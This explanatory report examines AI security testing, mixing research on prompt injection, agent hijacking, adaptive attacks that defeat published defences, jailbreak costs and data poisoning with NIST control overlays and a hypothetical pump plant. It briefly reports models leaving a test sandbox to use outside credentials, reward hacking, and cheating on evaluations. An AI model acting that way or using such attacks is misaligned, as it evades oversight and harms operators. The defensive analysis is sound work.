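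The weakest assumption is that an attacker's documents are no more dangerous than ordinary ones. The attacker writes them to cause the error. They can change wordings that failed or practise on a similar model first, so the 200th attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. They can also reuse a false reading that works, because the pump model gives the same output for the same input until someone changes the model. The assessors' 0.1% applies to ordinary documents and doesn't limit how often such an attacker can succeed.

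Testers could use attack documents in their trials, but the attacks may not be independent of one another. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small language model and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks known to be weak spots. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks, and the other copy in 11.

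The researchers attribute this to the tools mostly rewording a few tricks. The test was small, although the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. If a vendor's 3,000 attacks were really 12 attacks in different words, the 95% upper bound would be about 22% instead of 0.1%.

### The federal agent-hijacking tests of January 2025

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured how much difference a determined attacker makes. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents running on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting hijacking.

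The testers used AgentDojo, a public test environment from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, the agent comes across an indirect injection while working on a user's legitimate task. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the injected instructions. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions.

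AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for this model. They practised on a random selection of the office tasks and tested the attacks on the rest, where the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

The model was the same in both cases, so the increase came entirely from the better attack. A buyer who had seen only the first figure would have thought the agent far more secure than it was. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

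CAISI also found that repetition raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some tasks must have been much harder to bring about than others. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, partly because an average gives equal weight to a harmless email and the theft of a user's files.

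The percentages are out of date, because developers have since released much more resistant models. The gap between 11% and 81% is still a good reason for a standard to require attacks designed for the system under test.

### Twelve defences that seemed to work

An 11% attack success rate was already poor for an agent with access to someone's bank account. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences for language models, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests. Some protected against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its own safeguards.

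The original tests had mainly used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated searches. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attacker repeatedly proposes prompts, scores the results and changes the most promising versions. The team automated this process in several ways and ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences.

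| Defence | How it works | Earlier or fixed test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect injections | No comparable figure | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time with a different request and compares its actions | No comparable figure | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

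An attacker's knowledge of a defense can matter a great deal. Attackers who knew MELON's design soon learned to add an instruction telling the model to behave innocently during the second run.

These rates are close to a worst case. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power and showed them how confident each detector was, which an outsider might not be able to see. They tested each defence on its own and warn against using the rates to rank the defences. They say detectors can still be useful against unsophisticated attackers.

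The results show that fixed tests greatly overstated how well these defences worked. Nasr and colleagues argue that any security test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", so how convincing a good result is depends on how hard the testers tried to break the defence.

Participants in a larger contest found weaknesses in every model it covered. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt.

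For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts. New successes should have become rarer if the contestants had been running out of weaknesses, but some later successes may have reused earlier tricks. The contestants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their attacks, which real attackers usually can't do.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks on the more robust models in this contest were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round.

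Testers' methods also change quickly. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues compared people with their automated search on a selection of scenarios. As a group, the people succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. By July 2026, OpenAI had trained an automated attacker that beat human testers, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). It succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, while people succeeded in only a small share. A security result from 2025 may therefore be weak evidence of how a system would withstand current attacks.

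### Prompt-injection rates by number of attempts

Some developers now publish attack success rates after different numbers of attempts in their system cards, the reports they release alongside new models. The next table combines figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The tests differ, so only rows with the same test are comparable.

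| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Benchmark of strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Agent using a graphical interface, without added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Indirect prompt injection, July 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
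| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Indirect prompt injection, July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Indirect prompt injection, July 2026 | Not given | 20.0% within 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Gray Swan's public tracker, December 2026 | Not given | 2.3% within 15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Gray Swan's public tracker, December 2026 | Not given | 94.3% within 15 |

The best recent models are hard to hijack, but an attack success rate of 2.3% within 15 attempts is still a problem for an organisation that runs many agents. An attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 100 tasks like those in the tracker could expect to succeed on about two of the tasks.

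The formula from the 3,000-trial example overestimates these success rates. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would have succeeded within 10 attempts 38% of the time and within 100 attempts 99% of the time. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, probably because some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. Testers therefore have to measure the rate for 100 attempts rather than calculate it from the rate for one.

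A test in which every attack fails does not rule out successful attacks under other conditions. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were independent, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate at 2.3%, but only for attacks like the ones Anthropic tried. With Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, but attackers using a graphical interface succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with added safeguards.

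GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate varied widely with the choice of attack. The model failed on 0.05% of the direct injections from OpenAI's automated attacker, but on 20% of the indirect injection cases in the table. The tests differed in both the type of attack and the number of attempts. OpenAI had also used its automated attacker to train the model, so the model's strong resistance to that attacker is not surprising.

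Test results also depend on the format of the attack. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with longer conversations in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 2.7% with single prompts and 24.7% in longer conversations, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Three Amazon models were more vulnerable to single prompts, so neither format is always the harder test.

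Another approach is to measure the cost of a successful attack. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, looked for jailbreaks that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. Finding one for xAI's Grok 4.5 cost about $58. The same search found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from which FAR.AI infers that finding one would cost more than $14,200, according to its press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

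A guided search can also find far more jailbreaks than a random one. In FAR.AI's tests on Grok, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks produced these jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 attacks guided by experts, a success rate about 12 times as high. FAR.AI used only published techniques, so a more inventive attacker might do better.

### A secure system can still be unsafe

Good security doesn't make a system safe either. The pump plant could protect every password, check every supplier and encrypt every sensor reading, and the model could still miss failures in a newly bought type of pump. A security test might not reveal this, because no attack is involved.

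Language models can also do well on one kind of test and poorly on another. In July, injection attacks on Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.6% of the time. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 39% of scenarios.

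Gray Swan's tracker also covers reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Two Google models had the best results on prompt injection, but OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places on reward hacking. Reward hacking can happen without an attack. For example, a maintenance assistant told to reduce the number of open work orders might close them without arranging any repairs.

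Federal documents do not always classify this kind of behaviour as a safety matter. NIST's Federal Register request for information on securing agents, for example, mentions it alongside hijacking. A standard would need to specify which section covers it, or each team might assume the other had tested for it.

Some security measures can make a system less useful or even less safe. The detector PromptGuard discards any document it flags as suspicious, along with any information the agent needed from it. During one attack in the experiment with the two attack tools, the agent with PromptGuard completed only 16% of its users' real tasks. If the plant's assistant discarded a technician's note because part of it looked like an injection, it might lose the technician's warning about a leaking seal.

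### Does safety engineering already cover the worst case?

Safety engineers could object that they already look beyond average conditions. In a hazard analysis, they start with an accident, such as a burst seal, and work out what could cause it. In a stress test, they push the system past its normal limits, for example with extreme temperatures or missing sensor readings. Neither method depends on how often these conditions occur in normal use.

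The objection is partly right. Security testers could use a hazard analysis to identify which failures could injure someone, and so which attacks to try first. Some safety equipment also works regardless of what causes a failure. A mechanical relief valve opens at a set pressure, whether the pressure rose because a part wore out or an attacker changed a setting. If the plant had a simple vibration alarm with its own sensor, an attacker who fooled the model would still have to defeat the alarm.

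A hazard analysis can underestimate the risk of an attack when engineers use the probability of accidental faults to decide what to ignore. Suppose each of two sensors misses a fault once in 1,000 times. If the sensors fail independently, both will miss the same fault only once in a million times, and the engineers might reasonably accept that risk. An attacker who controls the network that carries both signals can falsify them together, so the one-in-a-million estimate no longer applies. Engineers look for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply, but an attacker can create one that does not exist in normal operation.

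Stress tests also tend to use conditions engineers chose in advance. A model might handle a missing sensor, a noisy sensor and a very hot day, yet fail on a small, carefully calculated change to normal readings. Testers are unlikely to find that change unless they search for it, using the results of each attempt to plan the next.

A safety team could add deliberate causes of harm to its hazard analysis and adaptive attacks to its stress tests. It would then be testing security, even if it called the work safety testing, and would need a threat model and people who know how to attack AI systems. The plant could have one team do both kinds of testing, as long as the test report stated which attackers the team imitated and how long it spent on the attacks.

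## What would the security section require of developers and operators?

Tests measure how well an AI system withstands attack, but developers and operators must also build and run it securely. Much of a security section would therefore set out what they must do before and between tests. The developer trains the model, and the operator runs the AI solution that contains it. At the pump plant, the vendor is the developer and the plant is the operator, though the plant takes on some of the developer's duties whenever it retrains the model.

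In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks advice. No federal document appears to contain "shall" requirements for AI security that a test standard could copy. The closest is NIST's series of control overlays, most of which NIST has not yet written.

### How NIST turns attacks into controls

The controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue are safeguards such as restricting access or keeping logs. Each has a code such as AC-6, where AC stands for the access control family. A number in brackets after the code marks an enhancement of the control. NIST groups the controls into baselines for systems of low, moderate and high impact. A control overlay adjusts the controls for one kind of system.

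A January outline from NIST (2026) shows how the agency plans to write the overlay for predictive AI. It covers two uses, screening job applications and predictive maintenance. NIST's description of predictive maintenance closely matches the pump system.

NIST builds the overlay in three steps:

1. It maps the attacks in its taxonomy, and the known ways to reduce them, to controls in SP 800-53.
2. It identifies the controls that an organisation should already have because they belong to the moderate baseline.
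3. It tailors the controls to the use. It can change the wording of a requirement, fill in a value that the catalogue leaves open, or add to the discussion that explains the control.

One example is AC-6, least privilege, which limits people and programs to the access they need for their assigned tasks. NIST links it to attacks .011 and .013, which are model poisoning and data poisoning in the taxonomy by Hamin and co-authors. The link makes sense because model poisoning requires write access to the model, and data poisoning requires write access to its training data. AC-6 is already in the moderate baseline, so a typical federal agency applies it to its staff accounts.

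The tailored text extends least privilege to services, models, data pipelines and AI agents. NIST suggests that organisations consider separate identities for the software that trains the model, the software that runs it and the software that monitors it. Each service account should have access only to specific datasets, model files and computers. At the plant, the retraining program could read the repair records but not change them. A contractor could add a record for a pump they had just serviced but not edit last year's records. The forty people who share a database password would each need their own account.

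However, NIST put all of this in the discussion and used the verb "consider", so an assessor would struggle to fail the plant for running the training software and the live model under one account. NIST adds discussion to all eleven sample controls in the outline, fills in a value for one and doesn't change the required wording of any. An earlier version of the project page told organisations they could borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as applied to them. That is reasonable for guidance, but whoever writes a test standard would have to decide which suggestions become mandatory.

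The mapping also needs checking. The sample for detecting denial-of-service attacks cites only .031, the code for model extraction, although the taxonomy has a separate code, .014, for attacks that exhaust a model's computing power. None of the eleven samples cites .023, the code for backdoor poisoning. AC-6 does not cite .024, the code for targeted poisoning, which would cover an attack on the three most dangerous pumps. NIST describes the selection as incomplete and lists 48 more controls it may add.

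A larger problem for the plant is the assumption that the AI system is moderate-impact. Under FIPS 199, the federal standard for these ratings, a breach that could kill someone is high-impact. If a burst seal could kill a technician, the plant would probably need the high baseline, even though predictive maintenance is one of NIST's examples. NIST intends to revisit the assumption.

The project is also late. NIST planned to release drafts of its methodology (IR 8605) and the predictive AI overlay (IR 8605A) by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 June. It planned to follow them with volumes on generative AI, developers and agents, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In early December 2026, NIST's project page listed nothing newer than the January outline, so the first two drafts were more than five months overdue. The outline still uses the project's old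 abbreviation, COSAiS, because NIST didn't update earlier documents when it changed the name to COSIS.

### Six sample requirements

The security section could sort its requirements into six groups, and the table gives one sample requirement for each. The "shall" wording is illustrative, and the last column shows which parts come from NIST's January outline and which are inferred.

| Group | Sample requirement | Evidence | Source |
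|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model and responsibilities | The operator shall keep a current threat model and name one organisation responsible for each defence in it. | The dated threat model, and a list of defences signed by the organisations responsible | SA-11(2) for the threat model. The named organisation is inferred from draft SP 800-239. |
| Data provenance and integrity | The operator shall verify the origin and integrity of all training data before each training run. | Records of origin, a log of changes and the result of each check | Inferred from SR-4 and SI-7, which NIST lists without tailored text |
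| Protection of weights and configuration | Whoever holds the weights shall give each person and program a separate identity with only the access its task needs. | The access list, a reason for each permission and a log of use | AC-6, with "consider" changed to "shall" |
| Limits on inputs, outputs and permissions | The operator shall block any input, output or action outside documented limits. | The limits, the reasons for them and a log of what the system blocked | Inferred from SI-10, SI-15 and AC-6 |
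| Suppliers and components | The developer shall list every outside model, dataset and library in the system and verify that each is authentic. | An inventory with versions and suppliers, and the result of each check | CM-2 for the inventory. The check is inferred from SR-11, which NIST lists without tailored text. |
| Monitoring, incident response and updates | The operator shall monitor the system for signs of attack and be able to restore a trusted version within a stated time. | Alerts, the response to each, and timed results from practice restorations | SI-4(2) for monitoring. Restoration is inferred. |

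### Threat model and responsibilities

The plant's threat model might include a contractor who can edit repair records, an outsider who has reached the sensor network, and a competitor with a customer account. It would list the defences that should stop each of them.

In enhancement SA-11(2), NIST wants developers to keep updating their understanding of threats from development through to deployment, and to track vulnerabilities in the model, datasets and tools. It assumes they use consistent methods whether the model comes from the same organisation or an outside vendor. The moderate baseline does not include SA-11(2), so an organisation could meet the whole baseline without it.

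When several companies share a system, security responsibilities are easily missed. The vendor might assume that the plant checks its repair records, while the plant assumes that the vendor's software rejects suspicious labels. NIST's draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, treats security as a responsibility shared by the centre's operator, its tenants and the owners of the models, though Mondaq notes that the draft emphasises the operator's obligations more. Naming one organisation responsible for each defence would show the plant and its vendor where each had been relying on the other.

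The threat model also has to state how much risk the plant accepts. Hamin and co-authors decline to recommend a level because it depends so much on the application. Someone at the plant would have to approve that level in writing, ideally a person with the authority to shut down a pump.

### Data provenance and integrity

The plant could check whether anyone has altered old records by using a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one label changes the code. The plant would calculate the hash when an engineer approved the month's records, store it where contractors could not change it, and calculate it again before retraining. If the two codes differed, the plant would know that someone had changed the records after approval.

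A hash cannot detect a record that was false from the start. The contractor could enter the wrong label on the day of the repair, or an attacker could imitate a faulty sensor while the plant collected its routine readings. The plant would need independent evidence to catch either problem. For example, if the storeroom issued a new bearing for a pump on Tuesday but the repair record lists the pump as fine that day, an engineer should check the repair record before it is used to train the model.

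The requirement would have to apply to each source, such as a website or data supplier, because nobody could compare every document used to train a large language model with independent evidence. The developer would also have to record which sources it had not checked.

### Protection of weights and configuration

Encryption protects weights on a stolen disk. But the server has to decrypt them to run the model, so an intruder who controls the server can usually copy them.

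The holder of a large model can slow a thief by limiting how fast data leaves the network. At 10 megabytes a second, copying a one-terabyte file of weights would take about 28 hours, perhaps long enough for someone to notice. The pump model might be only five megabytes, which would take half a second to copy, so the plant would have to rely on keeping people off the server.

Attackers can also extract information by querying the model. NIST addresses this under SC-7(10), which covers preventing exfiltration (the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system). NIST suggests testing whether an attacker could plant data that later helps them extract more, and basing the frequency of tests on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is.

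Configuration should have the same protection as the weights. Suppose the plant's software opens a work order when the estimated chance of a breakdown passes 30%. Raising that threshold to 95% would suppress most warnings without changing the model, so testing the model alone would not reveal the problem. NIST warns that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive system's behaviour, and it widens the usual impact analysis to include the data pipeline and the model's behaviour.

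NIST has a separate guide, SP 800-218A, on secure development of generative AI and dual-use foundation models (large general-purpose models that people could also use to cause harm). It identifies the parts of a model that are critical to security and good practices for securing them. NIST would like to map these practices to SP 800-53 controls when it has the resources, which would help anyone writing the developer's half of a security section. The pump vendor's model is small and predictive, so it would fall outside the guide's stated scope, but the vendor could still follow the advice on protecting model files.

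### Limits on inputs, outputs and permissions

The plant could start by checking sensor readings against physical limits. A large pump's casing does not heat up by 50 degrees in one second, and a pump whose motor is drawing full power should be vibrating. Software that blocked impossible readings would leave an attacker with fewer ways to alter the signal, though an attacker who knew the limits could stay within them.

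NIST's list of further controls includes SI-10(5), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. This control suits the plant because it owns the sensors and could have each one sign its readings digitally. It does not suit NIST's other example, screening job applications, because an employer has to accept a résumé from anyone who applies.

Limits on queries mainly delay attacks. With a limit of 100 a day, for example, an evasion attack that needs 1,000 queries would take ten days. An attacker with ten accounts could still finish in one day, unless the plant also watched for accounts that behaved alike.

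NIST recommends checking the data that enters a predictive model for inserted system commands, as programmers already check web forms for database commands typed by attackers. This is easy for the pump model, which takes only numbers, but not for the maintenance assistant, since "close all orders for pump 14" might be a legitimate request. Limits on the assistant's permissions are more reliable. The plant could require a technician to approve any closure the assistant drafts, or block the assistant from closing orders whenever it reads a supplier's manual.

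The plant's operator also has to decide what happens after the software blocks a reading. If the software discarded odd readings, an attacker could silence a sensor by sending nonsense through it. Treating a blocked reading as a possible fault and sending a technician would be safer, although an attacker could then keep technicians busy checking healthy pumps.

### Suppliers and components

An inventory lets the plant quickly check whether it uses a component newly reported as malicious. NIST would extend the usual record of a system's configuration to include machine-learning libraries, model architectures, data pipelines and the computing environment, which a conventional inventory may not cover.

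Digital signatures are one way to verify that a component is authentic. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the publisher is honest. Many of the MCP servers that Ox Security flagged could have carried valid signatures, because they were malicious from the start. The plant would also have to ask how the supplier had tested the component, and run any untested component with as few permissions as possible.

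NIST fills in a value for only one of its sample controls, vulnerability scanning (RA-5). The organisation scans when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on its own risk assessment. A plant that retrains its model every few months might scan each time, but NIST doesn't say what counts as significant. A standard would have to define this, because a vendor could otherwise call every retraining minor.

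NIST also encourages developers to reuse threat information from existing systems. If the pump vendor has fifty customers and discovers poisoned records at one plant, the other forty-nine customers need to know. A "shall" requirement could set a deadline for telling them.

### Monitoring, incident response and updates

Under SI-4(2), operators would use automated tools to track activity around the datasets and the model, look for attempts at poisoning or evasion, and alert the right people. Operators would also watch for damage caused by their own actions. NIST gives the example of uncontrolled retraining that uses so much computing power that the system stops working for its users.

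Monitoring can take a long time to detect a targeted attack. Suppose the model normally gives about four warnings a year, at random times, for the three most dangerous pumps combined. Six months without a warning would then happen by chance about 14% of the time (*e*⁻², because the expected number is two), so the plant could not conclude much from the lack of warnings alone. It would learn more by checking each week that the model still gave a warning when fed a few saved readings from past breakdowns.

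The overlay has little on what to do after an attack. None of the 59 controls that NIST names in the outline comes from the catalogue's families on incident response or contingency planning, presumably because the moderate baseline already covers them. But an ordinary recovery plan restores the latest backup, which for a poisoned model is also poisoned. If the contractor began altering records in March and the plant kept only three months of old versions, it would have no clean copy by September. The restoration requirement in the table would make the plant keep older data and models and practise finding the last version it could trust.

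NIST plans to fill part of this gap by updating SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. This split would resemble the one between a security section and a safety section, except that it would group misuse with malfunctions. NIST may also update its guidance on logs to cover forensic evidence and events in a model's life cycle.

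These plans follow a workshop with more than 400 participants, some of whom warned that automated attacks and failures of AI agents may unfold faster than people can respond. If the maintenance assistant could close 500 work orders in a minute, telling a manager within an hour would not help much. The requirement for agents should probably include an automatic stop, for example after five closures in ten minutes.

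### Guidance outside the overlays

The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) may be easier for an organisation's managers to use than a list of controls. It starts from outcomes that an organisation should achieve and adds considerations specific to AI. The outcomes fall into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Because respond and recover have their own chapters, the Profile could help with the part of the sixth group that the overlay leaves to the baseline.

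The Profile has a wider purpose than a test standard. Only one of its three focus areas, "Secure", deals with protecting AI systems. The other two cover using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The plant could ignore both when writing requirements for the pump system, although it might want them for its overall cybersecurity programme.

The December 2025 draft also gave each outcome a priority from one to three for each focus area. After receiving more than 1,400 comments on the draft, NIST preferred to drop the priorities. Its *Discussion Essay* (2026) explains that they vary between industries, could conflict with those in other NIST profiles and might soon be out of date. Dropping them is sensible for a document that any organisation can use, but it leaves the author of a security section without a federal ranking of what to do first. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* reports that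 by mid-November 2026 the agency had renamed the project and was still reviewing comments.

In 2025, the Defense Department issued its own guide to tailoring cybersecurity for AI. The guide adapts the department's existing risk management process, so it is most useful to military programmes and their contractors. A civilian plant would have to separate the advice on AI from the department's procedures.

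The four parts of MITRE's SAFE-AI framework (environment, platform, model and data) offer a quick check on the six groups. The sample requirements on weights and training data cover the model and data directly, and the inventory covers much of the platform. The environment is covered least, since none of the six samples specifically covers the network between the pumps and the server. A complete section would need a requirement there, for instance that the plant encrypt and authenticate sensor readings sent to the model. The check could also miss an attack that wears down the technicians with false alarms, because people are not one of the four parts.

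### Can ordinary security controls protect a weak model?

The plant could meet all six sample requirements and still have a model that an attacker can fool, because passwords and logs do not help the model recognise a carefully altered vibration signal. Megas and colleagues acknowledge that some vulnerabilities are inherent to the model, its training data or the machine-learning infrastructure, which can make them difficult to mitigate.

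NIST and some of its commenters have disagreed about how much of AI security ordinary controls cover. In the draft Profile, NIST writes "standard cybersecurity practices apply" for outcomes where it found nothing specific to AI. Its example is encryption, which works the same way on model weights as on any other stored data. Commenters replied that language models bring risks that standard controls do not cover, including theft of weights, prompt attacks and problems with training data. Both points can be true, since the encryption is the same but stealing a model gives the thief an unusual advantage, a private copy on which to practise attacks.

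In April, NIST preferred to replace the phrase with a statement that it had identified no AI-specific considerations for a cybersecurity programme. This claims less, because it reports what NIST found without implying a consensus on standard practice. But in the definition it wanted to attach to the new phrase, NIST still called an organisation's existing programme sufficient for AI systems "within the context of acceptable risk".

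The best argument for ordinary controls is that they limit who can reach a weakness and how much damage an attack does. Hamin and co-authors point out that the impact of an attack may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. Suppose one malicious manual in 50 causes the maintenance assistant to close a work order. If a technician has to approve each closure and catches nine out of ten bad ones, only one malicious manual in 500 leads to a missed repair. The plant could reduce the risk further by accepting manuals only from suppliers it has vetted, but this would not make the assistant itself any more resistant to malicious manuals. The calculation assumes that technicians read what they approve, and some may stop doing so after a few months of routine approvals.

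Access controls help less when the attacker needs the access for legitimate reasons, as a contractor does to record repairs or an applicant does to submit a résumé. The operator then depends more on detecting the attack and on a model that resists it.

In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports moving towards securing AI systems by continuously monitoring and updating them. The proof extends to AI the logic Kurt Gödel used in 1931 to show that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If NIST is right, the requirement to monitor and update deserves at least as much weight as the requirements that apply before deployment. Each update gives an attacker another chance to introduce poisoned data, so the plant would have to repeat its data checks every time.

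For weaknesses that remain, the section would need a requirement on how the model itself performs under attack. The closest control in the January outline is SA-15(1), on quality metrics. NIST says these metrics can include resilience against known types of attack, and that it does not expect organisations to deploy models that miss their targets. But each organisation sets its own targets, so a vendor could choose one that almost any model would meet.

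## How would a tester check those requirements?

If a vendor can choose its own targets for resisting attack, a buyer needs to know how the testers attacked the system and how hard they tried. No federal document appears to set out a full procedure for such a test. An assessor would have to assemble one from older security standards, research on attacks, and NIST's guidance on other kinds of evaluation.

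### Federal guidance in 2026

In January, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its guide to automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. A security tester could follow it when running a fixed set of known attacks whose results a computer can score. NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines on other kinds of evaluation.

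On 24 November, NIST asked for comments on SP 2400-801, a draft announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability people gain from an AI system, for example when a chatbot helps an amateur write malicious code. Measuring uplift helps an assessor judge the risk of misuse, but it does not show whether an outsider can hijack the chatbot.

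NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published its own guide to evaluation practice in July. The guide excludes red teaming, and it refers readers to AI 800-2 and several other documents for problems specific to testing agents. Neither guide therefore covers testing by a human red team that adapts its attacks to the target.

In a letter about the outline of the TEVV standard, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, urged NIST to make adversarial testing a foundational part of the standard instead of an optional appendix. An organisation that is short of time or money can skip an appendix. NIST had published no full draft by the end of July 2026, so it is not yet clear whether it agrees.

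### Setting the threat model and the attack budget

The testers first use the operator's threat model to decide which attackers to imitate. The Chamber recommends persona-based red teaming, in which each tester plays a particular kind of attacker. At the pump plant, one tester could play the contractor with access to the repair records, and another could play the outsider on the sensor network.

The Chamber also asked NIST to distinguish the evaluator's intent from the threat model. For instance, two teams could both imitate the contractor, but one might confirm that the check on repair records works as designed while the other looks for a way around it. A report that mentioned only the contractor would not show which the team had tried.

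The testers also need an attack budget, which limits the time, queries, computing power and expertise they can use. A real contractor might spend two years at the plant, while the testers may have only four weeks. Extra access can make up for some of the missing time. If the testers receive the weights, the training code and a list of defences on the first day, they won't spend those weeks finding out what the contractor would learn on the job.

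Testers also need the right expertise. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit supported by AI companies, asked NIST to set out how evaluators should involve specialists in fields such as biology, cybersecurity and chemical engineering. It was mainly concerned about misuse, but the pump testers need specialists too, because machine-learning experts who know nothing about pumps might waste days on vibration signals that no bearing could produce.

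Nobody can say in advance how large a budget is enough, but the testers can record when they find each new attack. If they find five in the first week, two in the second and none after that, that team would probably find few others with more time. If they are still finding two a week when the money runs out, the report should describe the number of attacks found as a minimum.

### Inspecting the records

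The testers inspect the system before attacking it because inspection takes little effort and may reveal an easy way in. They compare the access list with the people who actually work at the plant, recalculate the hashes of approved data, and check each downloaded component against the inventory. They can also test the requirement for least privilege in a minute by logging in as a contractor and trying to edit last year's repair records.

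Checking whether the records are true takes longer. Suppose the plant has 20,000 repair records and the contractor has altered 200 of them, or 1%. If the testers compare 300 randomly chosen records with storeroom receipts, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the contractor altered only ten records to hide failures of the three most dangerous pumps, the chance falls to about 14%.

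The testers would do better to check every record for those three pumps, only about 200 if the plant's 300 pumps have similar numbers of records. These calculations assume that the receipts are genuine and that a tester would recognise a false record when comparing it with the receipt.

### Running known and adaptive attacks

The testers first run published attacks and any that worked in earlier tests. If a known attack succeeds, the plant can fix the problem before paying for a longer search. For the maintenance assistant, a good starting collection may be the families of "universal" attacks from the hijacking contest that CAISI helped to analyse, because they often worked in other scenarios and on other models.

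A vendor that knows which attacks a tester will use can train its model to resist those particular attacks. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation program, launched in July, addresses the same problem in performance testing by keeping the test data secret. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the program will first test models that process images and text on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The program does not test security, but a laboratory could keep its attacks secret in much the same way.

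The testers then design adaptive attacks. For evasion, they use the weights to search for small changes that make a failing pump look healthy. They should develop the attacks on one set of recorded breakdowns and measure the results on another, as CAISI did with its office tasks. Otherwise they might report an attack that works only on the first set.

Poisoning tests are slower because the testers must retrain the model for each attempt. If retraining the small pump model takes 20 minutes, one computer could try 1,440 sets of altered records in 20 days. A large language model may take months to train, so its testers could poison only a smaller model or a fine-tuning run. They would have to rely more on checking where the training data came from.

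Testers should score an attack by its effect on the system, because the assistant might say it has closed a work order when it hasn't, or close one without mentioning it. AI models can also cheat on agent evaluations, a problem that NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* covers. An automated attacker might edit the score file instead of hijacking the assistant, so a person should check a sample of the recorded successes.

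### Testing the whole system

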